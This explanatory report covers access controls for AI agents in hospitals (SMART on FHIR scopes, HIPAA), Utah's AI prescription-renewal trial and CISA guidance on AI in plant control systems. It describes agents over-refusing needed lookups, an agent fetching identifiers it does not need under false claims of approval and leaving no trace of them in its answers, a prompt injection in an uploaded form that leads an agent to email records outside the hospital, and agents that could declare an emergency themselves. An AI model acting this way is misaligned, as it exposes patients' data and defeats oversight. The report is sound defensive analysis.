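The OCC's risk tiers give most weight to actions such as sending a wire. In a hospital, an agent can also do serious harm without changing anything, for example by disclosing a diagnosis. Most US hospitals already have a way to limit what outside software reads and writes in a patient's record. It relies on two standards from HL7, a standards organisation for health data. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) defines a format for health records and an interface for requesting them. SMART on FHIR defines how an app gets permission to use that interface.

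FHIR divides a record into resources. An Observation holds a measurement, such as a lab result or blood pressure reading, and a Condition holds a diagnosis. A ServiceRequest is an order for a test or referral, and a MedicationRequest is an order for a drug. The share of US hospitals with FHIR interfaces rose from 84% in 2019 to 93% in 2024, according to ASTP/ONC's *Beyond Traditional APIs* (2026), a presentation by the federal office for health technology.

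### From launch to token

Suppose a physician is about to see Rosa, who has diabetes, and wants an agent to review her recent blood tests. The current specification, HL7's *SMART App Launch*, describes how the agent's app gets an access token.

The hospital first registers the app with its record system, a one-time step that fixes the web addresses the app may use. When the physician opens Rosa's record and starts the app, the record system gives it an identifier for the open session. The app sends this identifier to the hospital's authorisation server with a list of the scopes it is requesting. The server applies the hospital's rules, may ask the physician for approval, and returns a code that usually expires within about a minute. To exchange the code for an access token, the app must send a secret whose hash it included in the first request, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot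 use it.

The app receives the access token along with Rosa's patient number and the scopes the server granted, which may be fewer than the app requested. HL7 recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour. The server can also issue a refresh token, which the app uses to get a new access token with the same scopes or narrower ones. The app attaches its access token to every request, and the FHIR server checks the expiry time and the scope before it replies.

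The token remains tied to Rosa even if the physician opens another patient's record, because SMART does not notify the app of the change. If the physician then asks the agent to "repeat the test for this patient", the agent could draft the order for Rosa. The agent should therefore always display the name of the patient whose record it is using.

### How a scope limits access

To let the agent read laboratory results and nothing else, the server can grant this scope:

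`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

In full, the scope also identifies the code list that defines "laboratory". It has four parts.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `patient/` | Only the patient selected at launch |
| `Observation` | Only measurements, not diagnoses, notes or prescriptions |
| `.rs` | Read and search, but not create (`c`), update (`u`) or delete (`d`) |
| `?category=laboratory` | Only laboratory results, not blood pressure or other observations |

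The prefix `user/` covers every patient whose data the user can see, and `system/` is for software that runs without a user. An asterisk stands for all types of record, including any the hospital adds later, such as genetic data. The scope `user/*.cruds` therefore lets an agent do anything the physician is allowed to do through the interface.

Some scopes allow more than the task requires. HL7 gives the example of an app that records blood pressure and needs `patient/Observation.c`, which also lets it add other kinds of observations. A faulty agent with this scope could add a false laboratory result.

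### Drafting an order without signing it

The physician wants the agent to read Rosa's results and diagnoses and draft an order for another blood test, but not to sign the order. The app could request four scopes:

- `launch`, to receive the details of the physician's open session
- `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`, to read her results
- `patient/Condition.rs`, to read her diagnoses
- `patient/ServiceRequest.c`, to create an order for a test

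FHIR gives each order a status, such as "draft" or "active". Suppose the hospital treats draft orders as unsigned and active orders as signed. The server would then handle the agent's requests as follows.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search Rosa's laboratory results | Allowed | The Observation scope covers it |
| Read Rosa's clinical notes | Refused | No scope covers documents |
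| Read another patient's results | Refused | The token covers only Rosa |
| Create a draft order for a blood test | Allowed | The agent may create a ServiceRequest |
| Change the draft to active | Refused | The agent has no update permission |
| Create a new order that is already active | Refused only if the hospital has added a rule | The scope allows any new ServiceRequest |
| Prescribe a drug | Refused | No scope covers a MedicationRequest |

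Under this design, the agent could skip the draft and submit an active order directly, because permission to create an order covers both drafts and signed orders. The scope language allows a narrower permission, `patient/ServiceRequest.c?status=draft`, but a hospital's server may not support it. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* says the federal certification rule requires such filters for conditions and observations. The hospital therefore needs its own check that rejects any order from the agent unless its status is "draft".

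A refusal can also be hard to notice because, instead of returning an error, the server may report success and leave out the records that the agent is not allowed to see. An agent that receives a shortened list could conclude that Rosa never had a certain test and draft a duplicate order. The agent's summary should state which kinds of data it had permission to search.

### The user's own permissions

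A scope cannot give an agent more access than the user already has. A request succeeds only if it satisfies all three conditions:

allowed = granted scopes ∩ the user's permissions ∩ the hospital's other rules.

SMART covers only the first. HL7 leaves the other two to the record system, so the same scopes can produce different results for different people. Here is how one hospital might set its rules.

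| Person who starts the agent | Read Rosa's results | Draft a blood test | Submit an active order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Yes | No | No |
| A nurse on her care team | Yes | Yes | No |
| A nurse in another department | No | No | No |
| Her physician | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a rule for the agent forbids it |

The user's permissions give the least protection when a physician starts the agent, because the physician is allowed to sign orders. The hospital needs a separate rule for the agent, just as a bank needs payment limits for an agent that works for a customer with full access.

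An agent that prepares all of tomorrow's visits overnight runs with no user present. With a `system/` scope, it could read every patient's results, limited only by the hospital's policy for that app. A safer design would keep the broad credential in ordinary scheduling software, which would give the agent a separate token for each patient scheduled for a visit.

### Emergency access

If Rosa arrives unconscious, a physician outside her care team may need records that the usual rules block. Hospitals handle this with "break the glass" access, in which a clinician declares an emergency, gets temporary access and accepts that someone may review it later.

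HL7 describes a label that software can attach to a request to mark it as an emergency. A comment in HL7's *Break-Glass description needs clarifications* points out that the label alone is unsafe because anyone who can send a request could add it. The server has to check that the user has the right to declare an emergency. In *Privacy Consent on FHIR (PCF)*, a design by IHE, a group that publishes guides to health data standards, the authorisation server makes this check and then issues a token marked with the emergency purpose.

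A working system described in Patients Know Best's *Break The Glass* issues a token that gives access to one patient's records for 30 minutes, and it records who asked for the token. Those limits would also suit an agent that helps in an emergency, but a person should declare the emergency. An agent that could declare one itself could bypass every other restriction, and a prompt injection claiming that a patient had collapsed might be enough to make it do so.

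### What scopes do not limit

A scope does not restrict the purpose of a request. With the same token, the agent could review Rosa's results for her visit or look for patients to include in a marketing campaign. Radov (2020) asked in *Purpose of use in HTTP operations?* how an app could state its purpose, and one reply mentioned proposals to add this to SMART. IHE's emergency token includes a purpose, but the software that requests the token supplies it. Unless the server can check that purpose, it is no more reliable than AgentCap's declared purposes.

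Scopes do not limit the number of records either. A token with `user/Observation.rs` can fetch one patient's results or, within the hour, those of every patient the physician can see. The hospital has to set a separate limit on the server. HL7 notes that giving apps large data sets matches current practice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls excessive access the main risk for an agent that helps write clinical notes, because the software that connects it to the record system can typically access much more than one patient's relevant history.

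Sensitive facts are also difficult to separate from routine ones. The laboratory scope includes HIV tests and drug screens as well as blood sugar. A scope can exclude all of Rosa's notes, but if it allows a note about her diabetes, it cannot hide a sentence in that note about violence at home. It cannot reveal her age without her name and address either, because all three are in the same Patient resource.

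SMART also can't control data after the server has sent it. Suppose the hospital lets the agent read forms that patients upload, and one contains a hidden instruction to send Rosa's results to an outside address. The agent reads the results with a valid token and sends them with its email tool. The FHIR server handles only the read, which is permitted. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a proposed security design for health care, warns that this kind of leak can happen unnoticed if nothing restricts where the agent may send data.

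The simplest protection is to give the agent no tool that sends data outside the hospital. If the agent needs such a tool, a network rule can limit the tool to approved destinations, such as the hospital's own laboratory. Data labels like CaMeL's could allow more precise rules. The hospital also has to consider less obvious ways data could leave, such as a web search whose query contains Rosa's name and diagnosis.

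### How well agents handle health records

The first widely used test of agents on a record system was *MedAgentBench* (2025). Clinicians wrote its 300 tasks, such as finding a lab result or ordering a drug, for a simulated system with 100 patients and more than 700,000 records. The best of 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of the tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*.

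Top scores have since risen above 90%. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a revised version of the agent software raised GPT-4.1's score to 91%, and to 98% with a memory component. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) reports 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.0% for the team's own medical model. That model's predecessor often chose the right clinical action but wrote the order incorrectly, for instance by leaving out a required field or using the wrong code, so the server rejected it.

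The original MedAgentBench does not catch every such mistake because it never carries out an agent's orders. It checks only that the software can read the order, then reports success to the agent. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also found that the benchmark's pass-or-fail score can hide large differences between runs. The study ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs, using two small models at two settings for randomness. With the larger model and more randomness, the agent placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and its orders varied between runs in all 43. In 26 of them it ordered something in some runs and nothing in others, and in 28 it changed a recorded value, a dose or the substance to be tested. The smaller model with little randomness varied in only 3 of 20 tasks, so these rates are a poor guide to how leading models would behave.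 The variation is still a reason for a hospital to repeat its tests and compare the orders as well as the scores.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 100 tasks based on real consultations. The agents needed an average of 27 tool calls per task, and the test checked whether their orders had reached the record system. GPT-5.5 completed about nine in ten MedAgentBench tasks but 46% of the PhysicianBench tasks, and it completed only 28% in all three of its runs. Newer models may do better, but with results like these a physician would need to check the agent's whole plan before signing an order.

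### Agents that read more than they need

These benchmarks measure whether an agent finishes its work, but not whether it opens data it doesn't need. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) tested for such unneeded access in *Accessed, never disclosed*, using 374,000 trials with five models and 100 synthetic patients. The agents had one tool each for clinical information, laboratory results and identifiers such as names, addresses and social security numbers. Five of the nine tasks, such as assessing kidney function, did not require identifiers. The researchers put a unique marker in each identifier to detect whether it appeared in the agent's answer.

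They asked for each of these five tasks in seven ways. One was a plain request, and the others added pressure, for example by claiming an emergency or saying that someone had already approved every tool call. The agents' prompt contained either no privacy instruction, a brief one, a strict hospital policy or encouragement to use every tool. The table covers the first three conditions.

| Model | Trials with an unnecessary identifier lookup | Trials where the answer showed no sign of the lookup |
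|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

The pressure caused most of the unnecessary lookups. With a plain request, the three weakest models looked up identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials, but a false claim of approval raised this to between 43% and 76%. The strict policy reduced the unnecessary lookups but did not eliminate them. When given the brief instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 was too cautious and skipped 15.4% of the lookups that other tasks required.

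A hospital that reviews only an agent's answers would miss many of these lookups. Under the strict policy, between 48% and 93% of unnecessary lookups by the three weakest models left no identifier in the answer. Reviewers could find them in the hospital's access log if it records the agent's task with each request.

Lee and colleagues then tested three checks that could block DeepSeek's lookups before they ran. All three nearly eliminated the unnecessary lookups that would not have shown up in its answers. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a checker, blocked every unnecessary lookup and 0.57% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no errors, but the researchers had given it the correct label for each task. A hospital that knows the task in advance can get much the same protection from SMART by leaving the Patient resource out of the token. It needs a model as a checker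 only when staff can ask the agent for anything in their own words.

The study used simulated tools that answered every request, and it did not test agents against instructions hidden in documents. Its results therefore show how agents respond to pressure from a user, but they don't measure how often agents would leak real records to an attacker.

### What record systems let agents write

In current hospital systems, agents mostly prepare work for a clinician to finish. Epic, which holds 43.7% of the US acute-care hospital market, offers a tool that listens to a visit, drafts the note and queues orders. The clinician reviews the draft, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Microsoft's assistant sends suggested orders to Epic's software, and clinicians complete them under their hospital's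 guidelines (Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic*). Oracle Health's agent also creates orders from the conversation (Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*).

Hospitals will soon be able to build more agents themselves. Epic's Agent Factory, which lets staff create agents without writing code, should be widely available in 2027. A few organisations already use it, including ECU Health, which built an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients.

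Tools built into the record system don't necessarily use SMART, which HL7 designed for outside apps, so a hospital has to ask the vendor how it limits those tools. Outside agents do use the standard interface. ChatGPT, for example, can connect to Epic through FHIR interfaces that the hospital has approved, according to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*. Vendors differ in what they let such apps write, and *ClinGuard* (2026), which proposes a control system for clinical agents, says a hospital must confirm write access before deployment. Utah's trial of prescription renewal goes further than drafting tools by letting an AI system act without a physician's approval in some cases.

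### What US law requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on health privacy. It covers most health care providers and insurers, and the companies that handle patient data for them. It has no special rules for AI agents, so a hospital has to apply HIPAA's general duties to them.

The minimum-necessary standard requires an organisation to limit its use and sharing of patient data to what the purpose requires. It does not apply when a provider requests or receives data for treatment. Inside a hospital, it works mainly through roles, so the hospital decides which kinds of data each group of staff needs, and staff don't have to justify each request. Lee and colleagues therefore describe their test, which requires every lookup by an agent to be necessary, as stricter than the law. A hospital that wants this restriction has to impose it through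 its own rules and tokens.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires technical protection for electronic records. Three of its requirements matter most for agents:

- **Access control.** Only authorised people and software may reach patient data, each user needs a unique identity, and the organisation must have a procedure for emergency access.
- **Audit.** The organisation must record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. If an agent uses a physician's password, the log will attribute its actions to the physician. With SMART, the log can record both the physician and the app.
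- **Risk analysis.** The organisation must assess threats to the data and reduce them to a reasonable level, which would include the risk that an agent sends records to a stranger.

SMART alone does not meet these duties. HL7 states that login checks, session time-outs and audit logs are outside the SMART specification, so the hospital's record system has to provide them.

A company that runs an agent for a hospital and handles patient data must sign a business associate agreement. The contract limits how the company may use the data, requires it to protect the data and report breaches, and extends the same duties to its subcontractors. If the agent sends Rosa's results to another company's model, that company usually needs the same kind of contract. HIPAA generally stops applying if Rosa downloads the results and gives them to a consumer assistant she chose.

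The Department of Health and Human Services proposed major changes to the Security Rule in January 2025 that would make encryption and multi-factor login mandatory in most cases. The changes would also require a written inventory of the technology, including agents, that handles patient data. The department has moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The new date is an estimate, and the existing rule applies in the meantime, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes.

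HIPAA does not require a hospital to register an agent, submit test results or get permission from the Department of Health and Human Services before connecting the agent to patients' records. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some medical software, but under the law on medical devices. The department usually learns of a problem from a complaint or a breach report. A hospital must report a breach that affects 500 or more people within 60 days of discovering it.

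## Utah's trial of prescription renewal by AI

In US hospitals, AI agents mostly draft orders for a clinician to sign. Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions itself, in a trial the state announced in January 2026. Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant and video visits with physicians, runs the system. A patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets, for example, answers questions online, and the system decides whether the pharmacy may supply enough for another 30, 60 or 90 days. In the first phase, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The trial was still in that phase seven months after it began.

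### How the state set its rules aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can let a company test a product that a state rule would otherwise block, but only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose of these tests is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

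The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), was signed in October 2025 and lasts 12 months. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its system authorises a renewal, and not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber. Both promises hold only while Doctronic keeps to the terms, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

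Doctronic supported its application with its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI and the clinician chose matching treatment plans in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of how well the AI can judge whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months.

### The limits in the agreement

| Limit | Term in the signed agreement | What enforces it |
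|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Only the 192 on an attached list, with no controlled substances | A contractual ban, plus software blocks on controlled substances |
| Renewals only | 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug already prescribed, with no change of treatment | Doctronic's software |
| Repeats | A "limited number" before the patient must see a clinician | Contract, which gives no figure |
| Identity | A check by an outside identity company | That company's software |
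| Current prescription | A photo of the label or bottle, then a search of pharmacy records | Doctronic's software |
| Escalation | A physician takes over complex, conflicting or worrying cases | Doctronic's AI, or a request from the patient or pharmacist |
| Insurance | None | Nothing in the signed text |

The system searches pharmacy records through Surescripts, a network that holds patients' dispensing histories. Suppose a patient photographs an old bottle of 20 mg tablets, although her doctor has since prescribed 10 mg. Surescripts shows the newer prescription, and the system must pass the case to a physician. If the doctor had instead told her to stop taking the drug, Surescripts would show no newer prescription, and the system would depend on her to say that she had been told to stop.

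Escalation to a physician is the least certain of the software limits. Ordinary code can check a drug's name against a list, but the AI has to judge whether "a bit dizzy lately" is a side effect that needs a physician. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. If it fails to ask a question, everyone who reviews the case later may miss a problem.

Doctronic runs most of this software, so the state can't block individual renewals itself. It relies on monthly reports, audits and its power to cancel the trial. After the first phase, the pharmacist is the only person outside the company who can stop a renewal before the patient gets the drug. Doctronic must label each renewal as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer it to one of the company's physicians.

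The list of drugs is broader than some official descriptions suggest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes it as excluding injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests, and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug for which the memo proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence.

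The agreement protects the state against claims but does not require Doctronic to carry insurance. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the company had obtained malpractice cover anyway, and the office now says that participants must either carry such insurance or self-insure. Self-insurance protects a patient only if the company has enough money to pay. The office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 it proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial.

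### What 250 renewals without an error could show

The signed agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone there. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a different rule, under which physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. The signed text did not require this, but the office later amended it to include a similar rule. Each group of medications now moves to the next stage separately after 250 prescriptions, if the office approves. This is an improvement because, under the original rule, 250 patients who mostly took cholesterol drugs could have ended advance review for blood thinners too.

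Suppose physicians find no errors in 250 renewals. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 3/250 = 1.2%.

A true rate above 1.2% would therefore produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. For a sample of *n* renewals, that threshold is about 3/*n*.

| Renewals reviewed, with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence | Errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
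|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A sample of 250 is large enough to reveal frequent mistakes, but it will probably miss a rare, serious one. If the system overlooks a dangerous drug interaction in one renewal out of 2,000, the sample has an 88% chance of containing no such case.

The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every error, that later patients resemble the early ones and that the software stays the same. The renewals sampled from a group of medications may not represent every drug in it. The agreement's cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, so 250 renewals could include only one or two for some of them.

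Doctronic's agreement includes a measure of how often physicians agree with the AI but sets no minimum rate. Utah's second renewal trial, run by Legion Health for psychiatric drugs, does set minimums. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and 99% of the next 1,000. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. If all four were errors by the AI, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3.6%.

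### Results so far

In the first five months of the pilot, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For the other 9%, the reviewing physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

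The 97% is a generous measure because only the cases that the first physician questioned got a second opinion, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The 91% does not imply a 9% error rate, since asking for more information does not mean that the renewal was dangerous. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. The sample was small and the reviewers worked with Doctronic, so the independent evaluation that the state has begun will be better evidence.

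The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians thought it was right in 69% of these and too cautious in 31%. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients who wait for a physician unnecessarily, but the earlier reviews would then have tested a stricter system than the one in use.

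About three months after the launch, a status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and three months is too short to detect some of the harm an unsuitable long-term drug can do.

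Outside security testers found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that software blocks prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The main concern is people who try to manipulate the system, and Becker's Hospital Review mentions the worry that people with substance use disorders could try this with automated systems to obtain drugs. If ordinary code enforces the list of drugs, even someone who completely fools the AI cannot get an opioid from it.

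### Objections from doctors

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without this judgment a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that practising medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. This is a good answer for patients in the first phase but a weaker one for those in later phases, when a physician would see the renewal after the pharmacy did, or not at all. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

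In a May memo, the office responded to a related criticism, that the system decides without the patient's full medical record. It pointed out that pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone, and that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Requiring a full record could exclude many of the people the trial is supposed to help. But the office conceded that a full record matters most for long-term illness. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their record or accept a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline both.

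It also proposed stricter rules for some drugs. Before each renewal of the blood thinner apixaban, for example, the system would ask about bleeding and planned operations, and refer any worrying answer to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit after about 90 days. These rules adjust the controls to the drug, which a general threshold of 250 cases cannot do.

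In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, also warned that using AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, argued that the contract leaves Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear, TechTarget reported. The office responds that every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician and that patients keep all their legal remedies. A patient may still struggle to show who was at fault if the named physician never saw the case.

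### More trials in Utah and interest elsewhere

Utah has expanded the programme despite the objections. In October 2026 it approved three more health trials (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Current participants include August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Nolla Health, whose system can diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it.

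Starting a treatment is riskier than continuing one, so the office requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage of such trials. To advance, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases and never miss a mandatory stop, such as when a patient is pregnant. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

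Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the office must approve any extension. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the office's published answers allow two. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, but those talks have not yet led to a trial like Utah's. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Texas and Wyoming also have programmes for waiving rules that are similar to Utah's.

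### Where the Food and Drug Administration stands

Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law also does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Federal drug law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner, which helps explain why the named physician matters even when the AI makes the decision.

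The FDA also regulates medical devices, which include software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A program that only forwards refill requests to a doctor's inbox would not normally count as a device. Congress has also excluded some software that advises health professionals, if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software. Doctronic could argue that its system fits this exclusion while physicians review every case, but the argument becomes much weaker once renewals go straight to the pharmacy. The company could still describe the system as part of medical practice, which the states regulate, but a state waiver does not determine whether software is a device.

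If the FDA treated such a system as a device, its requirements before sale would depend on the device's risk. Most low-risk devices need no advance review. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. A product with no similar one on the market can use the De Novo route, which might suit a renewal system. High-risk devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials. For AI software, the agency generally expects a statement of the intended use, a risk analysis and test results, plus evidence of security if the product connects to a network. In draft guidance from January 2025, it also recommended that makers describe the training data and report performance for different groups of patients.

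A maker normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve a plan for changes in advance. The plan specifies which parts of the software may change and which tests each new version must pass. Doctronic's idea of tuning its system to approve more renewals might fit such a plan if the company first reran a fixed set of difficult cases. Adding injectable diabetes drugs, which Pavelle hopes to do, would be a larger change and might need a separate review.

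Utah's agreement has no comparable test for new versions. The office must approve amendments to Doctronic's proposal in writing, but the proposal already allows regular updates to the system's safety settings and further training on clinical results. Physicians could therefore approve 250 renewals by one version of the software, and a different version could issue the renewals that follow.

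## AI in industrial control systems: the 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners

A wrong command at a water plant can affect everyone who drinks the water, whereas a wrong renewal by Utah's prescription system affects one patient, and a pharmacist can still refuse it. Engineers have long designed such plants assuming that operators and software will make mistakes, so the plants already have many of the limits an AI agent needs. In December 2025, nine security agencies advised plant operators on how to add AI without weakening those limits.

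### From the operator's screen to the valve

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, power lines and ventilation. At a water plant, for example, an operator might use a screen to enter a setpoint, or target value, of 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. A supervisory system sends this number over the plant's network to a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer near the equipment. The controller reads a flow meter and calculates how fast the dosing pump must run. If the flow doubles, the controller doubles the pump's output without waiting for the operator. A sensor further along the pipe measures the chlorine and sends the reading back to the screen.

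Engineers often divide an industrial control system into levels using the Purdue model. For each level, the table gives an example from a water plant and the AI uses that the agencies associate with it.

| Level | At a water plant | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pumps, valves and sensors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: controllers | The dosing controller | Small models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
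| 2: local supervision | The operator's screen | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning and purchasing | Language models and agents, often working on exported data |

An agent on the business network can affect a valve only if it has a network path to the valve's controller or a person acts on its advice.

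### What the agencies advise

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the December guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). The US National Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation also signed it, as did the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four principles:

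1. Understand AI. Staff should learn how it fails and how to check its output against other evidence, such as a second sensor.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job. An established technology may do it with less risk. Operators should also ask suppliers what AI their products contain and insist on being able to switch it off.
3. Set up governance and testing. Someone must be responsible for each system, and tests should start on equipment that isn't running the plant.
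4. Build in oversight and failsafes. People should take part in critical decisions, logs should record the AI under its own identity, and the plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

The guidance's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, since a problem can grow before anyone notices it. The advice is voluntary and doesn't list forbidden commands or specify how large a change should need approval, so each operator has to decide these limits.

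Plants may find it hard to fall back to manual control. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (cited in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Ordinary automation is therefore the more realistic fallback for most plants, and they should keep it working after they install an agent.

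Six of the nine agencies later issued advice specifically on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is stricter than the December guidance and recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would exclude most live control of a plant. The agencies say system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, after rating each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend signing commands and checking an agent's identity before every privileged request.

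Later advice was more general. In August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to run agents in isolated environments with oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). In October US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

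### An illustration: a chlorine dose

The following plant and its numbers are invented. An agent reads data on river quality and proposes chlorine doses. The current dose, which an operator approved, is 2.0 mg/L. The plant has four limits:

- **Approval.** The supervisory system holds any request that differs from the last approved dose by more than 0.3 mg/L until an operator agrees.
- **Range.** The controller keeps the dose between 1.0 and 3.5 mg/L.
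- **Rate of change.** The controller moves the dose by at most 0.02 mg/L a minute.
- **Safety system.** A separate device stops the pump if the treated water contains more than 4 mg/L of chlorine.

If *r* is the requested dose and *d* the current one, the controller first calculates

*c* = min(max(*r*, 1.0), 3.5),

which engineers call clamping. Each minute it then changes the dose to

*d* + min(max(*c* − *d*, −0.02), 0.02).

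| Agent's request (mg/L) | Operator's approval | Dose after clamping (mg/L) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Not needed | 2.1 | 5 minutes |
| 2.8 | Needed | 2.8 | 40 minutes |
| 20, from a missing decimal point | Needed | 3.5 | 75 minutes |
| 0 | Needed | 1.0 | 50 minutes |

Clamping turns the mistaken request for 20 mg/L into the highest permitted dose, which is probably still wrong. The operator's screen should show the original number, and the plant could reject such requests instead of clamping them. The approval rule has to measure changes from the last approved dose. If it measured them from the current dose, the agent could go from 2.0 to 3.5 mg/L in five steps of 0.3 without approval.

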